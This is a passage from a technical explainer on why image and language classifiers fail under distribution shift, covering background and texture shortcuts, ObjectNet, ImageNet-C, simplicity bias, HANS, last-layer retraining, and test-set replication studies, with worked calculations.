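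Xiao and colleagues also report that about 35% of the test pictures "require" their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. This figure includes errors caused by the pasting itself, so it overstates the role of background. In a worst-case test, they found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a network give the background's class instead of the object's. Someone could choose such backgrounds to cause errors, but they would rarely occur in ordinary photographs.

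Better networks depended less on background. The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on a larger version of the nine-class set, and 6 to 14 points for those trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers found that neither finer classes nor more pictures explained much of the difference.

### When background is legitimate evidence

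People also use context to recognize objects. A blurred shape beside a monitor on a desk is probably a keyboard, and a person who ignored the desk would make more mistakes. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argues that it would be unwise to discard context completely, because convolutional networks owe much of their success to it. The background seldom causes errors on ordinary photographs, and Xiao and colleagues found that it misled their network on only about 3% of the original test pictures.

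Let $F$ be the appearance of the object and $B$ the background. If the object is clear enough to settle the answer, then

$$P(y \mid F, B) = P(y \mid F)$$

and the background adds nothing. If the object is small, dark or half hidden, the two sides differ, and a good classifier should use $B$. But what it learns about $B$ is reliable only while backgrounds and labels go together as they did in training.

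Relying on background is a fault when the link between object and background changes in use and the object is clear enough to identify without it. A cow in plain view on a beach meets both conditions. A classifier used only with the ten cameras whose images it was trained on can rely on their scenery, as long as the same animals keep visiting the same places. The fault matters more when users care about exceptions. A biologist may want to know that a species has appeared outside its usual habitat, and a classifier that relies on habitat is most likely to miss the species in those pictures.

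An image classifier may lose little accuracy by learning to ignore background. The network trained on random backgrounds scored 73.23% on original photographs, almost 13 points below the network trained on the originals. But the network trained on same-class backgrounds, which were informative, scored 75.01%. Most of the loss therefore came from training on pasted pictures, and less than two points came from learning that backgrounds are useless. The comparison used one network per training set and nine easy classes, so the loss from ignoring background could be larger where objects are harder to see.

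### Household objects in unusual positions

Photographers choose their angles as well as their backgrounds. *Objaverse* (2022) points out that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues set out to collect pictures that people don't normally take. They paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and a phone app told each worker which room to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. The app chose at random among four kinds of room, 50 rotations and three viewpoints. It showed the required position with a drawn box rather than an example picture, to avoid influencing which chair or teapot the worker chose. The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the researchers kept 50,000 of them.

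ObjectNet has 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, far more than the 11 to 14 points that networks lost on the remade ImageNet test set. ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, got 29% right on ObjectNet. In a preliminary test, seven people correctly named about 95% of the objects in the scenes.

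Barbu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to the three properties they varied. ResNet-152's accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. However, they ranked the conditions by accuracy within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even when a condition has no effect. A class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If a network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would put its best and worst rooms about 15 points apart on average. The overall drop is well established, but these figures cannot show how much each property contributed.

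Borji found another cause. ImageNet pictures often show a single object, while many ObjectNet pictures show a cluttered room, with nothing to indicate which object the label refers to. He drew boxes around the labelled objects in the 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and ran six networks on the boxed areas alone. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full pictures. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%. He also found some wrong labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise. Even so, he estimates that adding 30 points to the original scores would leave a gap of at least 15 points.

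Retraining on a few examples did not close the gap either. When Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on eight ObjectNet pictures per class, accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39%. With 64 pictures per class, it reached 50%.

### Rotated objects against a plain background

Computer graphics allow a cleaner test of viewpoint, because the object, the lighting and the background can stay the same. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used detailed 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light. They rendered the objects against a plain background in ImageNet's average colour and tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network from Google, on the images. It classified 83.23% of the images from common viewpoints correctly, compared with 77.45% on ImageNet, so the artificial images were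 not themselves a problem.

With random positions and rotations, the classifier labeled the median object correctly in only 3.09% of pictures. This figure overstates the effect of rotation, because many of the random positions were so far from the camera that the object looked tiny. Distance doesn't explain all the errors, though, since ball-like objects, which look much the same from every side, did far better across the same range of positions.

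In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues varied one direction of movement or rotation at a time. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network had classified correctly and tried 100 random new values for each direction. For the median object, tipping it forwards or backwards caused an error in 83% of cases, changing its distance in 81%, turning it left or right in 69%, and sliding it sideways in 42%. The smallest rotation that caused an error among the 100 attempts was typically only 8 to 10 degrees, though many larger rotations caused no error.

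The researchers also tested AlexNet and ResNet-50 on the images that Inception-v3 had misclassified most confidently. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 99.4%, which the researchers take as evidence that the same poses cause errors in different networks. AlexNet's error rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% of cases, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%.

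One explanation is that the training photographs lack these poses. When Alcorn and colleagues added pictures of the 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training set, its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. Its error on seven other objects kept out of training was still 89.2%, so little of what the network had learned about how the 30 objects look from all sides carried over to other objects of the same class.

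### Texture against shape

In early accounts, convolutional networks recognise objects by shape, combining edges into wheels and windows, and these into a car. A rival view is that the networks depend mostly on texture, such as fur, feathers or skin, which they can identify from a small patch. Ordinary photographs cannot show which account is right, because a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur.

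*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first compared networks with people on images without texture. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on line drawings made from the edges in a photograph. But these pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, which alone might explain the failures.

The main experiment therefore set the two cues, shape and texture, against each other. The researchers used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the surface appearance of another, to make pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. They made 1,280 such pictures across 16 categories, starting only from photographs that all four tested networks had classified correctly. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, then a patch of visual noise that limited further processing in the brain, and then clicked on a category.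 The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

| | Answers matching the shape | Answers matching the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue. Both people and networks gave many such answers, because the automatic process made some pictures hard to recognise. The table shows which cue prevailed in the remaining answers, so it does not measure accuracy.

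The preference for texture comes largely from the training photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its answers matched the shape 81% of the time, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on the original photographs.

Another experiment suggests why ordinary ImageNet training doesn't produce this result. The researchers tested BagNets, networks that classify an image from small patches without using how the patches fit together. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet included the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When it was trained and tested on the repainted pictures, the figure was only 10.0%. So a network can score well on ImageNet without using the overall shape of an object.

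When repainting changed only the style of the pictures, the share for which the standard ResNet-50 had the right label in its top five fell from 92.9% to 16.4%. Some of this loss would affect any network, because repainting removes information. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on them by the same measure, so about 14 points of the 76-point drop may reflect harder pictures, and the rest comes from what the standard network had learned. The network trained on repainted pictures also scored 82.6% on ordinary photographs, although it had never trained on any.

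### Noise, blur and bad weather

Image quality can worsen while the object, its pose and its background stay the same. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test made by damaging ImageNet's validation pictures in 15 ways. These include the noise of a photograph taken in poor light, blur from a moving camera, snow, fog, and the blocky marks left by heavy file compression. Each kind of damage has five levels of severity. Networks must not train on these pictures, so the test measures how well they cope with unfamiliar damage.

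Some kinds of damage hide more than others, so the benchmark compares each network with AlexNet. For a network $f$ and a kind of damage $c$, let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the error rate at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$\text{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The final score is the average over the 15 kinds of damage, times 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, which means it made roughly three-quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it got 76.7% of the pictures wrong.

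A network can get a lower score even when damage harms it just as much. Suppose that one network gets 40% of clean pictures wrong and 80% of damaged ones, while a newer network gets 20% and 60% wrong. The newer one scores 75 measured against the first, yet damage raises both networks' error rates by 40 percentage points. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculate a relative score, which subtracts each network's error on clean pictures before dividing. Both networks in this example would have a relative score of 100.

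Error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, but the relative score hardly improved, and by some comparisons it got worse. The newer networks made fewer mistakes on damaged pictures mainly because they made fewer on all pictures. The gains also depended on the kind of damage. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet when only the brightness changed, but 89% as many when the pictures were blurred as if seen through frosted glass.

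## Why training favours cues that later fail

Training can leave a model unprepared for a new form of input in two ways. The form may be so rare in the training set that the model learns little about it. The training set may also contain a spurious cue, which is a feature that predicts the label there but not in general. For example, grass predicts cows if most of the cows in the training images are standing on grass. A model that relies on a spurious cue is using a shortcut.

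Standard training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training examples small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far the model's output $f(x_i)$ is from the right answer $y_i$. A rare form makes up a small part of this average. The 334 questions were 0.8% of the *Wall Street Journal* parser's training sentences, so the parser could fail on every question and still have a low average loss. Adding questions to the training set fixes much of this problem.

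Adding more data from the same source doesn't fix a spurious cue, because each new photo of a cow on grass reinforces it. Training needs examples in which the cue and the label don't match. Spurious cues often occur alongside a shortage of some kinds of example, since a cue looks reliable only while examples that contradict it are rare. The parser had both problems because its training data contained few questions, and in the statements, the noun before the verb was usually the subject.

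### A calculation with two cues

Suppose that a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. In the training photographs, the animal's shape indicates the right class 90% of the time and the background does so 95% of the time. Given the class, the two cues are independent. Let $a$ be $+1$ if the shape suggests a cow and $-1$ if it suggests a camel, and let $b$ be the same for the background. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds that the animal is a cow:

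$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid a,b)}{P(\text{camel}\mid a,b)} = a\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} + b\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.20\,a + 2.94\,b$$

The best rule answers "cow" when the total is positive. Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the rule follows the background whenever the two cues disagree. This is the right policy on the training distribution, where the cues disagree in 14% of photographs and the background is right in about two-thirds of those. But the rule gives the same answers as one that ignores the animal, so on any set of photographs it is exactly as accurate as the background cue.

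| How often the background is right | Shape and background | Shape only | Shape, coat and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (as in training) | 95% | 90% | 98.1% |
| 50% (uninformative) | 50% | 90% | 90.0% |
| 5% (usually misleading) | 5% | 90% | 81.9% |

The rule in the second column has exactly the right weights for the training distribution. It has not overfitted, and a million more photographs from that distribution would not change its weights. It would score 95% on a held-out test set from the same distribution, while the shape-only rule would score 90%, so developers who choose by that score will choose the brittle rule.

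The last column adds a third independent cue, the animal's coat, which is also right 90% of the time. Shape and coat have a combined weight of 4.39, so they outweigh the background when they agree. This rule is the most accurate in training, and it loses far less accuracy than the two-cue rule when the background is misleading. A classifier that used all the evidence in a picture would therefore be less brittle, but training often produces one that uses only some of it.

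### Why gradient descent settles on easy cues

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each weight by a small amount in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats. Take the simplest case, in which the score $s$ is a weighted sum of cues $f_k$ and the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$. With the usual loss, $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, each step changes the weight of cue $k$ in proportion to the average over the training examples of

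$$\frac{y\,f_k}{1+e^{ys}}$$

At the start of training, when the scores are near zero, a cue gains weight only if the average of $y f_k$ is nonzero. A cue that is high for one class and low for the other therefore gains weight immediately. A cue that is 0 for one class and either $-1$ or $+1$, equally often, for the other also predicts the label perfectly, but its average $y f_k$ is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. A network can learn to use this cue only after developing hidden units that respond differently to $-1$ and $+1$.

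By then, most examples may contribute little to further training. Once the easy cue has raised $ys$ from 0 to 4 on most examples, the fraction $1/(1+e^{ys})$ has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018, so each of them changes the weights about 28 times less than it did at the start.

The tendency of training to find simple rules is called simplicity bias. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made this precise by measuring how simple a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy from that feature alone. The easy cue above needs one piece and the harder one needs two. For a network with one hidden layer, they proved that training on both cues (plus irrelevant noise) gives the easy cue a weight larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The weights on the harder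 cue barely move from their random starting values.

They found the same thing in larger networks. In one dataset, each of 50 features predicted the label perfectly, but only one was simple. Shuffling the simple feature between examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling the other 49 together had no effect. When trained without the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

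In the cow and camel calculation, the background was at least the better cue. Shah and colleagues also tested networks on data with a simple feature that was right only 95% of the time, alongside complex ones that were always right. The networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored about 95% on held-out data, although 100% was possible. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift.

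These features are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the results apply more widely. Their most photograph-like images showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, and four standard image networks used only the digit to classify them. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that researchers use such artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity bias can also do harm in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, when one group of examples is harder for the model than another.

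### Shortcut learning

Simplicity is one part of a broader account by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* sorts decision rules by the data they work on. Overfitted rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts also work on held-out test data but fail out of distribution. The intended rule works on all three kinds of data.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives an example using small pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could separate them by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for the smaller moons. All three rules work on held-out pictures with the same layout, and nothing in the training set shows which one the designers want. A simple network learned to use location,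 and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Location is easy for this kind of network to use because it can add up the brightness of two corners and subtract that of the other two.

Shortcuts in real systems can be just as far from the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues describe a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in its scans. Because pneumonia rates differ between hospitals, recognising the hospital helped the system predict pneumonia, but this was no help at a new hospital. They add that enlarging a dataset rarely removes such opportunities for shortcuts.

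According to Geirhos and colleagues, which rule is easiest for a network to learn depends on its architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimisation method. A convolutional network, for example, could not have used location in the star and moon task, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. Because so many factors matter, the account is better at explaining shortcuts after the fact than at predicting them.

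A more recent experiment shows how much the choice can vary. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to judge strings of brackets. The networks could judge every training example correctly either by checking that the numbers of opening and closing brackets were equal or by checking that the brackets were properly nested. The two rules give different results for the string ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

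All the models scored at least 99% on strings like those in training, yet they behaved differently on strings like ")(". One-layer models never learned nesting, while models with two or three layers learned either rule, depending on the training settings and even the random starting weights. How simple a rule is therefore depends on the network and how it is trained, so "networks learn the simplest rule" is too strong as a general law.

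### Word overlap taken for entailment

Language models also learn shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models trained on MNLI, a standard collection of 392,702 such sentence pairs, were judging entailment by shared words. They described three rules of thumb such a model might follow.

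| Heuristic | What it treats as entailed | Example where it fails | MNLI pairs for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
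| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, so their counts overlap. The heuristics are right for 89%, 95% and 95% of the training pairs they apply to, close to the figures for shape and background in the calculation. The 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap are weaker evidence against it than they appear, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise only, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these with another shortcut, by treating such a negation as a sign of contradiction.

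McCoy and colleagues then built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. They tested four models trained on MNLI. DA ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, SPINN uses a parse tree, and BERT was then among the best language models. The last three columns below show accuracy where the heuristic is right, followed by accuracy where it is wrong. Guessing would score 50%.

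| Model | MNLI test set | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 97% / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% / 1% | 100% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% / 2% | 96% / 6% | 93% / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% / 16% | 99% / 4% | 98% / 16% |

The models answered "entailment" almost every time. Some of the sentences are hard for people too. Crowd workers got only 76% right, though three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers were about as accurate when the heuristics gave the right answer (75%) as when they gave the wrong one (77%), so the workers were evidently not using the heuristics.

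To test whether the training data caused the failure, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI, making it about 8% larger. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI score hardly changed. BERT was therefore capable of the task, but the original data had provided too little training signal for it.

However, the new examples could introduce another shortcut. In one version, the researchers left out passive premises that entail the hypothesis, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors", but kept passive premises that do not. BERT's accuracy on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned that a passive premise means "no entailment".

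### Retraining only the last layer

After ordinary training on MNLI, BERT got 0% of the pairs right when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". BERT may have lacked information about which noun was the subject, or it may have had that information and not used it. McCoy and colleagues thought the second explanation more likely, because BERT did well on other tasks that require telling subjects from objects.

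Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed how to test this kind of explanation in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks normally, froze every layer except the last, and fitted new last-layer weights on a small, balanced dataset in which the spurious cue did not predict the label. The new weights can use only features the network already has, so if accuracy recovers, the useful features were present and the old weights had favoured the spurious ones.

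In the cow and camel example, balancing makes the background right half the time. Its weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, and the shape decides.

One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The background matches the type of bird in 95% of the 4,795 training pictures. The researchers divided each dataset into groups, such as waterbirds on land, and recorded accuracy on the worst group as well as the average.

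| Dataset and task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | Background | 74.9% to 92.9% | 98.1% to 94.2% |
| CelebA: blond hair or not | Sex of the person | 46.9% to 88.3% | 95.3% to 91.3% |
| MNLI: entailment | Negation words | 65.9% to 74.7% | 82.8% to 82.1% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% to 70.1% | 92.1% to 87.2% |

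The worst-group results were close to those of Group DRO, which retrains the whole network and needs a group label for every training example. The averages fell because they reflect the training mixture, where the spurious cue is useful. The calculation has the same trade-off, since the rule that uses the background scores 95% and shape alone scores 90%.

A second test on Waterbirds needed no retraining. A network trained on the usual mixture scored 73.8% on its worst group, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on a plain grey background. Another network, trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, scored 38.4% on the original pictures and 94% on grey. Both had clearly learned to recognise the birds, though both started with weights from ImageNet, which helped because ImageNet includes many kinds of bird.

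Whether retraining helps seems to depend on how balanced the retraining data is. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that retraining did not beat ordinary training when the groups had the same proportions in both datasets. Earlier work had reported gains even when the new data was as unbalanced as the training set, which would have meant that developers did not need to know the spurious cue. But two methods that seemed to work without group labels had been balancing the groups indirectly. Developers therefore still need examples that contradict the cue, or a way to give such examples more weight.

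### Missing and mixed features

Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case using pictures of a digit above a car or truck, similar to those used by Shah and colleagues. When the digit predicted the label in every training picture, a new last layer could not recover the difference between cars and trucks. When the digit predicted the label in 99% of pictures, the new layer recovered nearly all of that difference. When coats and dresses replaced the vehicles, recovery worked even if the digit always predicted the label. The extreme form of simplicity bias may require both a perfect cue and a large difference in difficulty between the cue and the ignored feature. Shah and colleagues had measured only the networks' outputs, so they could not tell whether the hidden layers contained the ignored feature.

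Retraining the last layer also falls short for texture, a more practical case. When shape and texture conflicted, 21.4% of the answers from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 followed shape. Retraining its last layer on repainted pictures raised that share to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for the network trained only on repainted pictures. Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that the preference for texture depends largely on the last layer, which can give texture more weight even when the earlier layers have extracted good shape features. They still recommend retraining the whole network to get the strongest preference for shape.

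Zhang and Bottou (2023) argue in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions* that a trained network may lack features that would be valuable on other data, because training does not reward keeping a feature that adds nothing to those already present. They trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different random seeds, joined their features together, and fitted a new last layer. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 78.4% on ImageNet and from 37.9% to 49.7% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The copies had evidently learned different features, and combining them helped much more on the new task than on the original one. Because the task changed as well as the pictures, this is only indirect evidence about changes of form.

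Features can also be present but mixed together. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied convolutional networks on pictures with a digit beside an object. They found that a single feature map often responded to the digit in one place and the object in another. Averaging over the map merges the two responses into one number. A new last layer can change the weight of that number, but it can't separate the object from the digit.

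Chew and Wang measured the mixing by swapping either the digit or the object for one from another picture and recording how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the effect after ordinary training and 81.6% after last-layer retraining. They then replaced the plain average with a small trainable module that weights some positions more than others, and the object's share rose to 95.2%. The share was 95.6% in a network trained with uninformative digits.

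The gains in accuracy were smaller. Across six datasets, the module beat last-layer retraining by 1 to 4 points on the groups that contradict the cue. On Waterbirds, accuracy on these groups was 67.4% after ordinary training, 73.3% after last-layer retraining and 74.6% with the module. All three figures are far below the 92.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for their worst group. Chew and Wang used a smaller network that started from random weights rather than ImageNet weights. The two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that many of the useful bird features in the earlier experiment came from ImageNet rather than the Waterbirds pictures.

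## What a held-out test set can and cannot reveal

In the cow and camel calculation, the background rule's held-out score of 95% gave no warning that its accuracy could fall to 5%.

### What 10,000 examples guarantee

Suppose that a developer draws $n$ test examples independently from the training distribution and leaves them alone until the model is finished. Let $A$ be the model's true accuracy on that distribution and $\hat{A}$ the share of test examples it gets right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the two can differ by more than a margin $\epsilon$:

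$$P\big(|\hat{A} - A| \geq \epsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 examples, $\epsilon$ is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 points of the true accuracy. With 1,000 examples, the margin is 4.3 points. Methods designed for right-or-wrong answers give a slightly smaller margin, about one point for 10,000 examples. The inequality holds for any model and any distribution, as long as $\hat{A}$ and $A$ refer to the same distribution.

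A guarantee for a second distribution needs more terms. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Let $H$ be the set of rules that training could produce, and let $E_{\text{in}}(h)$ and $E_{\text{out}}(h)$ be the error rates of a rule $h$ on the training distribution and on the new one. Leaving out sampling error, the bound is

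$$E_{\text{out}}(h) \leq E_{\text{in}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d + \lambda$$

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ measures how much the two distributions differ, using pairs of rules in $H$. Each pair disagrees at some rate on each distribution, and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs. The term $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}$ that any single rule in $H$ achieves, so it is large when no one rule works on both distributions.

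To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves $\lambda$. On the new distribution, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often there than on the training distribution. On the training distribution, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these error rates and $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ gives the bound.

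To apply the bound to the cow and camel figures, suppose that $H$ contains only two rules, one using shape and one using background, and that the background becomes misleading. The rules then disagree on 86% of photographs instead of 14%, so $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 72 points. The shape rule is wrong 10% of the time on both distributions, so $\lambda$ is 20 points. For the background rule, the bound is 5 + 72 + 20 = 97%, close to its actual error of 95%. For the shape rule, it is 10 + 72 + 20 = 102%, which guarantees nothing, although the actual error is 10%.

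A held-out set can estimate only $E_{\text{in}}$, here the 5% and the 10%. Estimating $d$ requires only unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, because we can check whether two rules disagree without knowing the right answer. Estimating $\lambda$ requires labelled examples from the new distribution as well.

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data but has the same limit. The developer splits the collection into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. The developer repeats this until every part has been the test set, then averages the scores. All five parts still come from one distribution. If the developer splits camera-trap pictures at random, each part will probably include scenery from every camera. Splitting by camera would measure accuracy at unseen sites, but only a developer who expects the scenery to change would think of doing it.

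### Test sets rebuilt by the original recipe

Hoeffding's inequality also requires the choice of model to be independent of the test examples. If a developer fixes 1,000 models in advance and wants a guarantee covering all of them, the margin for 10,000 examples grows only from 1.4 points to 2.3. But people usually look at a score, change the model and test again. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that much of the theory no longer holds when choices depend on earlier scores. This can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which a model's score improves on the test examples but not on new ones from the same distribution.

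By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for almost a decade. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Recht and colleagues built new versions of both test sets to see whether classifiers would match their published scores.

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10. The original pictures came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million images filed under search keywords. The researchers traced the CIFAR-10 pictures back to their keywords because some classes had an odd make-up. The most common keyword for airplanes, for example, was "stealth bomber". They then picked new pictures with the same proportions of keywords. One researcher took the role of the students who had labelled the originals,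 and another checked the choices. They removed near-duplicates and ran no classifiers until the new set of about 2,000 pictures was complete.

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

| CIFAR-10 model | Original test set | New test set | Points lost | Errors multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
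| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.9 |

A straight line summarises the CIFAR-10 results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.69 \times \text{original accuracy} - 72.7\%$$

By this formula, a model that improves from 90% to 95% on the original test set improves from 79.4% to 87.9% on the new one, a gain of 8.5 points instead of 5. The slope for ImageNet was also above one, at 1.11. Adaptive overfitting should instead make gains smaller on new pictures, because later models have had more opportunity to fit the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded that reuse of the test sets probably didn't cause the drops, though they couldn't rule out a form of adaptive overfitting that affects every model about equally.

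The last column of the table complicates the claim that better models lost less. They lost fewer points of accuracy, but they started with fewer errors, and their errors increased by a larger factor. Points and ratios therefore give opposite impressions of which model held up best. The different accuracy scale used below largely resolves this problem.

### How much of the ImageNet drop came from the rebuilding

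The ImageNet team collected candidate pictures from the web and asked crowd workers to select those that showed the named object. The share of workers who select a picture is its selection frequency, and pictures with a low selection frequency tend to be less clear. Recht and colleagues tried to match their new pictures to the old ones by this measure. They also built two versions of the test set from pictures that more workers had selected.

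| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers checked the labels in all three versions by hand, yet average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on how they chose the pictures. Any error in the matching could therefore greatly affect the result.

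Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found such an error. As few as ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to flipping two groups of coins ten times each, where one group is fair and the other always lands heads. If you keep only the fair coins that landed heads every time, they have the same record as the other group but are still fair. Similarly, the new candidates came from a pool of mostly less clear pictures, so a candidate that eight out of ten workers selected was more likely to have scored that high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same count.

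To measure the effect, Engstrom and colleagues mixed the old and new pictures together and showed each one to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the matching was off by 4.5 points. Reweighting the new pictures to correct for this reduced the average accuracy drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. The new measurements are also noisy, and a statistical model that accounts for the noise estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

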